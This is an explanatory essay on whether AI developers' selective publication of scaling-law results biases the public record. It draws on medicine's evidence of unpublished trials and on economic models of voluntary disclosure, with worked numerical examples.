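# Publication bias and selective disclosure in industrial AI scaling research

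## What a scaling result is and how parts of it can go unpublished

Companies that develop large AI models publish curves showing that the models improve at a regular rate as spending on training increases. These companies also run the largest experiments in the field and choose which results to release. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when the direction of a result affects whether anyone publishes it. Selective disclosure is a broader term for any choice an organisation makes about which results to make public, whatever the motive. It is hard to tell whether either has made the public record of scaling research too favourable, because outsiders seldom learn how many experiments a company ran or how the unpublished ones turned out.

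### Training runs, compute and loss

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. During training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A training run is one such attempt, finished or not, with a fixed design, dataset and budget. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

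Loss is a model's average prediction error. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the model's overall loss is the average across every token in a test text. A probability of 0.5 for the correct word gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 gives only 0.11, so lower is better. Loss calculated this way is also called log-perplexity.

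A low loss does not guarantee that a model will do well on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, which test ability directly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Loss curves usually describe only the earlier stage, pretraining.

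### How a scaling law is made

Researchers train a series of small models on increasing budgets, record the loss each one reaches, plot loss against compute, fit a curve through the points and extend it to a budget that nobody has yet spent. The usual curve is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L(C) is the predicted loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes. A sets how far the curve lies above E, and the exponent a determines how fast that gap closes as compute grows.

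Exponents in language-model experiments are often small. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the gap by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the gap takes about a million times the compute. A small error in the exponent therefore causes a large error in the forecast of how much a bigger budget will reduce the gap.

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, which is a straight line with slope −a. Fitting picks the values of E, A and a that bring the curve closest to the measured losses, typically by minimising the sum of the squared errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a wrong value for the floor distorts the exponent, and recommends testing any fitted curve on a larger run left out of the fit. It also cautions against taking the word "law" literally, because the regularity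 holds within a family of comparable runs and can break when the design, data or evaluation method changes.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models (2020)* reported such power laws for loss against model size, dataset size and compute. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), later work has found the same pattern across many language and vision tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The best-known industrial case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began, and reported that the actual loss was very close to the forecast.

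Some selection of results is part of the method. Many studies train several models of different sizes at each compute budget and fit the curve only to the best of them, as *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does. This is reasonable for estimating the best performance a compute budget allows. But readers who see only the fitted curve cannot tell whether each point is the best of five runs or of fifty.

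### Why outsiders depend on these curves

Forecasters use scaling curves to estimate how capable future models will be, and regulators need a way to decide which models to scrutinize. Neither group can repeat the experiments at full size. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is an independent scaling study with budgets of up to 10^19 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, roughly the ceiling that Anthropic has given for most of its 2026 models, is ten million times larger. Most published scaling studies also use small models. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

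Outsiders guess at figures that developers don't publish. The research group Epoch AI lists a training compute figure for the Chinese model GLM-4 based on a published number, ten trillion training tokens, and a speculative one, 200 billion parameters. Six times their product is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and an error in the parameter count would change this result by the same proportion.

Policy proposals now rest on such numbers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's internal loss measurements and argued for using loss as a basis for shared safety standards among developers. Other proposals would regulate by compute. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) read Anthropic's figure as bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since it implied that frontier models need less compute than the drafters had assumed. Officials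 rely on developers for other documents too. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers objected in August 2025 to the delay of a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Where a result can drop out

A result can be dropped at six or more points between the experiment and publication. Each omission could have an ordinary explanation or a self-serving one, and outsiders cannot tell which.

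| What happens | An innocent reason | A self-serving reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop a run early | Hardware failed, or a bug made the loss jump | The loss was heading above the forecast |
| Analysts exclude a point from the fit | The model was too small to follow the trend | The point spoiled a clean line |
| A report omits a measure | The test no longer separates good models from better ones | The company's score stopped rising |
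| Nobody writes the paper | Writing takes time, and journals often reject null results | The result undercuts the team's own programme |
| Managers block the paper | It would hand a method to competitors | It makes the company's product look weak |
| The company does not release the model | It is unsafe, or too expensive to run | It was a poor return on a large budget |

Stopped runs are the hardest to trace because they never produce a final loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 report applies the power law to "properly-trained" models. The qualifier is fair because a run with a badly chosen setting is a poor test of scale, but there is no fixed line between proper and improper training. A developer who expects a good curve may look for faults only in the runs that don't fit it.

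Exclusions from the fit are easier to see, at least when authors mention them. Li and colleagues list several papers that disclosed exclusions. One dropped its smallest models, two left out early checkpoints (saved states of a model partway through training), and another removed outliers that performed badly because they had too many parameters or had seen the same data too often. These choices are all defensible, but they matter more when the fit uses few data points. Many papers didn't report how many points they used, and most of those that did used fewer than 50.

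A company can omit even the measure that belongs on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's 2026 chart plots loss against date, and Raschka asked for the same plot against training compute, which is needed to calculate an exponent. The newsletter Understanding AI observed that companies also stopped reporting results on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, presumably once scores stopped improving. There is a strong innocent explanation for this, since around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors and no honest score can go much above 93 per cent. OpenAI openly left out most of its results when it presented its forecast of GPT-4's coding ability. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and charted only one group. It reported in the text that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did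 worse than forecast.

Unwritten papers are the classic "file drawer", a term from medicine and social science for studies that were carried out but never published. *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes the scarcity of negative results in AI to the effort of writing them up, the few citations they earn and the likelihood of rejection. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for the equations of fluid flow. In 93 per cent of them, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims rested on weak comparisons. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish when the new method loses. The review covers only one subfield of machine learning, so it is weak evidence of how large companies treat their scaling runs.

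Google DeepMind has an internal review process that can block papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times described new rules there, and *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised them as a six-month embargo on certain papers and several approvals before publication. The Financial Times's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

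Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Disappointing performance, safety work or a shortage of chips could each explain such a delay.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who are suspicious of scaling research tend to combine three claims: that much of it is unpublished, that the unpublished part is worse than the published part, and that someone intends to mislead. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A company that hides its best methods from rivals leaves much unpublished, but its hidden results are better than its public ones. A laboratory whose staff never find time to write up failures will produce a flattering record without intending to mislead anyone.

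AI developers admit that much is unpublished. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs "rarely share this kind of data", referring to loss measurements over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see inside the companies. Measuring how much is missing requires a full count of runs to compare with the published ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload with the chip time it used. Such a log could show how much training never led to a publication, but not, by itself, how those runs turned out.

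Nobody can show that the missing results are worse without seeing them, or a fair sample of them, because the bias may not be detectable in the published record. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) describes a form of publication bias under which a third of the reported effects truly run in the opposite direction, yet the reported test statistics have the same distribution as in an honest literature with no such errors. Smooth scaling curves are therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. A record made before the outcome is a better safeguard, and *Dead Science Walking* (2026) names preregistration and trial registries as tools that other sciences built partly for this purpose. OpenAI did register its GPT-4 coding forecasts before training ended, but it disclosed them afterwards, and outsiders cannot know whether it would have published a failed forecast.

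OpenAI's 2026 release gives a rare look at previously private figures for 13 models, but they are hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, barely differ. So the figures improved slowly for years while they were private, and the public saw them only after they had improved sharply. Raschka, however, read the same chart as confirming that pretraining has not reached a plateau, a range of scale over which further growth brings little improvement.

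Both readings can be true because the chart plots loss by date. Loss can stay flat over time while the law relating it to compute still holds, if nobody is using more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had turned to improving a smaller model after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), called it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. This is thin evidence, but it would point to trouble carrying out larger runs and not necessarily to a broken law. Measurement could also play a part. Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the shape of the chart is an artefact, doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The same chart includes an unreleased internal model that did better than any released one, with a lower loss.

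Establishing intent requires evidence about reasons, such as internal messages, review rules, testimony, or a pattern in which a company publishes flattering results but not comparable unflattering ones. Companies mostly give commercial reasons. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The DeepMind accounts come closer to a self-serving pattern. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to DeepMind researchers, the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. The researchers said it also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a policy designed only to flatter Google would have allowed.

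## What other sciences found when they recovered unpublished studies

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have also asked whether published studies fairly represent all the studies carried out. In a few cases, a regulator or funder had kept a complete list of studies, and researchers compared it with the journals. These comparisons are the best available evidence of how much unpublished work can distort the published record. Outsiders have no such list of AI training runs, so the evidence applies to scaling research only by analogy.

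### A success rate too high to believe

Sterling (1959) gave one of the earliest warnings of publication bias, using only published papers from 1955 in four leading psychology journals. Many psychologists used significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is below 5 per cent and null otherwise. Only 2.7 per cent of the papers with significance tests reported a null result on their main hypothesis.

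Honest research could hardly have produced that figure. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would miss it one time in five. But Sterling could not tell what had happened to the missing nonsignificant results. Psychologists might not have written them up, journals might have rejected them, or authors might have reanalysed the data until something significant appeared. The published papers would look the same in each case, so only a list of all the studies started could distinguish between these explanations.

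### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a list. A drug company must register every trial it plans to use in an application to sell a drug, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. The company later submits the results and raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore cannot drop a failed trial from its application or choose a new measure of success after seeing the results.

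In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched the journals for each trial and asked the manufacturer about any they couldn't find.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
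|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journals reported 48 of 51 trials as successes, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 of 74, or 51 per cent. Much of the gap came from trials that were never published, but 11 papers presented a trial as a success even though the main outcome the company had specified in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine of those papers omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

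Turner and colleagues also used effect sizes to measure how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA record, so publication had inflated the apparent benefit by 32 per cent. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent.

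In the same FDA data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and favourable reporting of the published ones raised it further, to 0.41. Roughly two-fifths of the distortion therefore came from inside published papers, and finding the missing trials would not have corrected that part.

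The unpublished trials were weaker than the published ones, but they still favoured the drugs on average. Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials. The journals therefore gave doctors an exaggerated view of the benefit, though the benefit was real. A similar error would matter in scaling research too. Hardly anyone doubts that loss falls with compute, but forecasts are sensitive to the exponent.

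Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. The FDA's public files also have gaps. According to *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the documents the agency released on six antidepressants did not give the average improvement for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

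In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That was 47 per cent of the negative trials, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. The journals overstated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals had begun to require advance registration of trials, and US law had made it compulsory. Turner and colleagues thought these rules had played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

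One case from the follow-up shows how a paper can disclose everything and still mislead. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had each failed to show a significant benefit. A single article pooled their data, used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, and reported a significant result. The separate results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling the data with the original method would not have produced a significant result.

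### Why researchers leave null results unwritten

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) could identify the stage at which studies dropped out before publication. It used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US government-funded programme that runs survey experiments for academics on representative samples of Americans. Reviewers have accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals since 2010, and the programme requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so poor design is unlikely to explain why a study went unpublished.

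Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers whose experiments they could not find. They classed a result as strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, as null if it failed to support most of them, and otherwise as mixed. About 62 per cent of the strong results were published, compared with 21 per cent of the null ones.

Most of the difference arose before any journal had seen a manuscript. Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results (65 per cent), compared with only 4 of the 91 strong results. Among the results that were written up, publication rates were similar, at 10 of 17 for null results and 56 of 87 for strong ones. Coursol and Wagner (1986) did find a difference at the acceptance stage in counselling psychology, where journals accepted 80 per cent of submitted papers with significant results but only half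 of those with null results.

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even though some found it interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

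These academics had no product to sell, so many studies can go unpublished without any commercial motive. The expense of the data did not prevent this either, although Franco and colleagues had expected that researchers who had worked to win a grant would be keener than usual to publish whatever they found.

### When the sponsor sells the product

Commercial sponsorship is also linked to more favourable findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from an organisation that compiles medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely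 to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

Cochrane's reviewers could not attribute the gap to careless methods. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment). Readers who check each paper for quality may therefore miss bias in the choice of comparison, the analysis or the decision to publish.

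*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examined psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Differences in the trials' recorded features did not explain the gap, but publication bias accounted for an important part of it.

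A high success rate is weaker evidence of selective disclosure. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92 per cent). Some of this could be harmless selection, because companies test drugs in small trials before paying for large ones and abandon many that fail. AI developers likewise test designs on small models first, so if nearly all their largest runs went well, that alone would not mean they had hidden the bad ones.

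### How many hidden studies would cancel a finding?

Most fields have no complete list of studies. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, proposed a way to reason without one. He described an extreme case in which journals contain the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 per cent sit in file drawers. He then asked how many unpublished null studies it would take to cancel a published finding, which researchers call the fail-safe number.

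The calculation uses each study's Z score, which is its estimated effect divided by the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If there is no real effect, Z scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The combined Z score for k studies is the sum of their Z scores divided by √k. It is significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.645.

Now suppose there are also X hidden studies whose Z scores add up to zero. The sum of the Z scores stays the same, but the divisor grows to √(k + X). The finding is on the edge of significance when

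ΣZ / √(k + X) = 1.645

Squaring both sides and solving for X gives

X = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

If ten published studies each have a Z score of 2, the scores add up to 20, and 20² is 400. Dividing by 2.706 gives 147.8, and subtracting the ten published studies leaves a fail-safe number, X, of about 138. Rosenthal suggested that a finding was fairly safe if X exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so this example passes easily. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, noted that the fail-safe number was the second most common check for publication bias in reviews of psychology and ecology.

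The main objection is to the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, pointed out that selection makes this impossible if there is no real effect. All the studies together would average zero, so once journals have published those with the highest scores, the rest must average less than zero. If journals publish every study above the 5 per cent significance threshold, the mean Z score of the others is about −0.11.

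That small shift matters because it adds up over many studies. Iyengar and Greenhouse had raised the same objection in 1988 and derived a formula that allows for it. For the ten studies above, their formula lowers the fail-safe number from 138 to about 59, just under Rosenthal's threshold. If the hidden studies were mirror images of the published ones, each with a Z score of −2, seven would be enough to make the combined result nonsignificant. The correction was slow to arrive, and *Publication Bias and File-drawer Problem* (2008) reports that an earlier critic's manuscript spent almost five years in review before the journal rejected it.

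Scargle also showed that the method can lead readers to accept an effect that does not exist. In his example, researchers carry out 1,000 studies of a non-existent effect, and only the 50 with significant results appear in print, leaving 19 unpublished studies for each published one. By Rosenthal's formula, it would take about 78 unpublished studies per published one to cancel the finding. Readers might think that many unpublished studies implausible and accept the effect, although a quarter as many had produced it. The formula's result also depends on the size of the literature. With 100 studies and 5 publications, the true ratio is still 19, but the formula gives about 7.

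In the antidepressant trials, the assumption was wrong in the other direction. The unpublished trials had a positive average effect, so canceling the published finding would have taken more of them than Rosenthal's formula implies. Rosenthal co-authored the antidepressant study.

Even an accurate fail-safe number would be of little use for scaling research. It indicates whether an effect might be zero, and Fragkos and colleagues cite as a general weakness that it gives no estimate of the effect's size once the missing studies are included. A simpler relation is more useful:

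published average − full average = h × (published average − hidden average)

Here h is the share of the evidence that is hidden. In the antidepressant trials, h was 27 per cent, measured by patients, and the gap between the published and unpublished averages was 0.22. Multiplying h by this gap gives 0.06, which matches the difference between the average for all trials (0.31) and the average for published trials alone (0.37). Correcting a published average therefore requires knowing how much evidence is missing and how different its results are, and outsiders know neither for AI training runs.

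### Does the comparison hold for AI training runs?

Drug companies, like AI developers, own their data and profit from good results, but their commercial interest does not always favour exaggeration. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. The average effect was 0.73 in industry-funded studies and 1.99 in the others. Krauth and colleagues suggested that a company gains from caution at this stage, because overrating a drug would lead it to waste money on human trials. Once those trials begin, the company gains from results that help to win approval. Only 15 of the pooled studies were industry-funded, perhaps partly because others were never published.

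An AI developer has similarly mixed motives. Before a large training run, it needs an accurate forecast from its small models, because an overly optimistic one could waste the whole budget. After the run, it wants to impress customers and investors. So there is some reason to trust the scaling fits a company uses for its own planning more than the charts it selects for a product launch, though outsiders mostly see the charts.

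The small number of AI developers makes it harder to apply figures from medicine, because an average across many drug companies is a poor guide to the habits of a particular developer. Turner and colleagues cautioned that trials from the same company are not independent, because companies often plan their publications as a whole, but their two studies still covered 16 drugs from a range of manufacturers. Only a handful of companies can make the largest AI training runs, so a change of policy at one of them could alter much of the public record.

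Cost also affects which kind of selective reporting is likely. Scargle's example requires hundreds of attempts at the same experiment, and no company could afford to train its largest model hundreds of times and publish the luckiest result. Small runs are cheap enough to repeat and supply most of the points on a typical scaling curve, so selection among them is the closer parallel to psychology's file drawers. For the largest runs, the more likely problem is that a company doesn't report one expensive run with disappointing results.

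Scaling studies have no equivalent of the 5 per cent significance threshold. The FDA could call a trial negative because the company had said beforehand what would count as success, but no particular exponent marks a scaling study as a failure. Researchers therefore have less reason to push a result past a threshold, and readers cannot look for a suspicious cluster of results just beyond it. Publication bias can still occur without one. Scargle lists the steps a study must pass through to reach the literature. The first is to carry the study out to a stopping point fixed in advance, which a developer fails to do by ending a training run because the loss looks bad.

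The lack of a register is a greater obstacle. Turner and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both began with a list of studies that someone else had made before the results were known. AI developers may have comparable internal logs, but unless they open them to outsiders or register their training experiments publicly, nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 94 and 51 per cent figures for scaling research. Applying medicine's 32 per cent inflation to a scaling exponent would be guesswork.

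Drug companies had little reason to hide a success. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials of older antidepressants and all 15 positive trials of newer ones. Of the 23 unpublished trials of the older drugs, 22 had failed to produce a clearly positive result, so readers could safely assume that an unpublished trial had gone badly. AI developers also have reason to hide successes from their competitors, so an unpublished training result is much weaker evidence of failure.

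## What a developer's silence should tell an outsider

When a developer publishes nothing about a large training run, outsiders must decide whether the silence suggests failure. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know the quality of their goods and managers who know their company's prospects. Silence almost proves bad news in some of their models but is very weak evidence of it in others.

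A numerical example with invented probabilities makes these models easier to compare. Suppose a developer trains a model larger than any before it, and outsiders initially give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that loss is still falling with compute at the rate smaller models suggested. Call this claim "the trend continues". A run is clean if its final loss is close to the forecast and bad if it isn't. If the trend continues, a run is clean with probability 0.9, since a bug or a poor setting occasionally spoils one. If the trend has broken, a run is still clean with probability 0.4, because a single result can land near the old line by luck.

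A clean result is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely if the trend continues as if it has broken, so by Bayes' rule it moves even odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69 that the trend continues. A bad result is only a sixth as likely (0.1/0.6), so it lowers that probability to 0.14. Outsiders should hold these beliefs if the developer makes exactly one run and always reports it.

### When silence amounts to a confession

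Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who cannot lie but may say as little as they like. In his example, a seller offers a box of zero to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The label may give the exact number, a minimum or nothing. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by printing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

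Buyers can become this suspicious gradually. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The others average 2.9, so an employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal their grades too. This continues until employers assume that anyone who stays silent has a 2.0. Economists call this process unravelling.

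In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer adopts Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman can do no better than to show everything.

In the training example, unravelling means that the developer always publishes a clean run, so silence can only mean a bad one. The outsider's belief falls to 0.14, as it would if the developer had published the bad result, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it. If AI companies worked under these conditions, a law compelling them to disclose results would add nothing to a ban on false statements.

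The argument holds only under strict conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information and be able to check what the seller tells them. In Grossman's example, buyers can count the apples, but outsiders can rarely recompute the loss of an unreleased model. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

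### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release could move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One explanation economists took from his work is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and pass for uninformed.

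The grades example shows how far this protects people with bad news. Suppose a share p of the students have no grades yet and cannot prove it. Graded students reveal their results only above some threshold T. A student exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so T has to equal the average that an employer would assume for a silent student:

T = [p·μ + (1 − p)·F·m] / [p + (1 − p)·F]

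Here μ is the average for all students, 3.0. F is the share of graded students below the threshold T, and m is their average. If half the students have no grades, T is about 2.83, and graded students below that can safely stay silent. If only a tenth have no grades, T falls to about 2.48. If every student has grades (p = 0), T falls to 2.0 and unravelling is complete.

Silence is also weaker evidence in the training example if outsiders are unsure whether the developer made the run. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it did, and that it would publish a clean result and hide a bad one. They will hear nothing if there was no run or if the run went badly. The probability of silence is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if the trend continues and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if it has broken. Silence lowers their belief that the trend continues from 0.5 to 0.55/1.35, or 0.41, compared with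 0.14 when everyone knows that the run took place. If outsiders put the chance of a run at only 10 per cent, their belief falls only to 0.49.

Evidence that a run happened puts pressure on the developer to disclose, even if that evidence contains no results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the threshold for disclosure falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. The workload logs that Dean and Larsen proposed could have this effect on AI developers if outsiders could read them. A model that a company has announced and then delayed is already close to Grossman's box of apples, because outsiders know the company has information about it. A company can much more easily conceal an internal experiment that nobody outside has heard of.

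### When a good result helps competitors

Disclosure can also harm the discloser, most obviously when competitors learn from it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises the standard model, which the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Managers release information if it is good enough to outweigh the harm of releasing it, and withhold it otherwise. Suppose that revealing a grade sets a student back the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, and that students reveal only grades above a threshold T. A student at the threshold gets T − 0.3 by revealing and (2.0 + T)/2, the average of the silent students, by saying nothing. These are equal at T = 2.6, so the silent students average 2.3. An employer should still think less of a silent student than of a typical one, but should not assume the lowest grade.

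A fixed cost therefore weakens the inference from silence but cannot reverse it, because companies still publish their best results. A model can explain why a company would hide its successes only if the cost is higher for better results. Smith notes that economists have often criticised Verrecchia's model for leaving this out. In later models, the decision to publish depends on how competitors would respond. If a firm's good news would discourage them, as proof of a cost advantage might, the firm has a reason to publish beyond pleasing its investors. If the news would encourage them, as strong demand for a product they all sell would, the firm has a reason to keep quiet.

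Disclosing the results of a successful training run could help the developer or its competitors. A high test score published without the method shows a lead that competitors may find hard to close. Evidence that another tenfold increase in compute still improves performance helps every competitor deciding whether to buy more chips. The same developer might reasonably publish the score and withhold the scaling curve, although both are good news.

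A firm that hides its successes may also hide its failures. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can take an action that harms the firm, and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results, so its silence can mean either the worst results or the best.

A developer with a strong reputation may also keep good news private. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases where the audience has some information of its own about the sender. Among senders with good news, the weakest have the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make the sender look weak. A developer that everyone already believes to be ahead might gain little by publishing an ordinary clean scaling curve.

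Companies sometimes have reasons to publish bad news as well. Smith lists a reputation for openness, the risk of lawsuits over late disclosure, and the effect on competitors. Smith also cites a 2020 study in which managers disclosed bad news more often than standard models could explain. An AI developer might publish a disappointing training run to discourage others from attempting something similar.

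### The rule matters more than the secrecy

Suppose everyone knows that the developer made one run, but not how it turned out. An outsider thinks the scaling trend is as likely to continue as to have broken, and expects a clean result with probability 0.9 if it continues and 0.4 if it has broken. If the developer has a 30 per cent chance of publishing a clean result and a 10 per cent chance of publishing a bad one, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the trend continues, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82 if it has broken. Silence therefore lowers the outsider's belief that the trend continues from 0.5 to 0.72/1.54, or 0.47. If the developer is instead more likely to publish a bad result, with the two publication chances swapped, silence raises that belief to 0.53.

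| Chance of publishing a clean result (c) | Chance of publishing a bad result (b) | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.53 |

The probability of silence if the trend continues, minus its probability if the trend has broken, is 0.5 × (b − c), where b and c are the developer's chances of publishing a bad result and a clean one. What silence indicates therefore depends only on which chance is larger. Silence is evidence that the trend has broken if the developer is more likely to publish clean results, and evidence that it continues if the developer is more likely to publish bad ones. If the two are equally likely to be published, silence is not evidence either way, however little the developer publishes.

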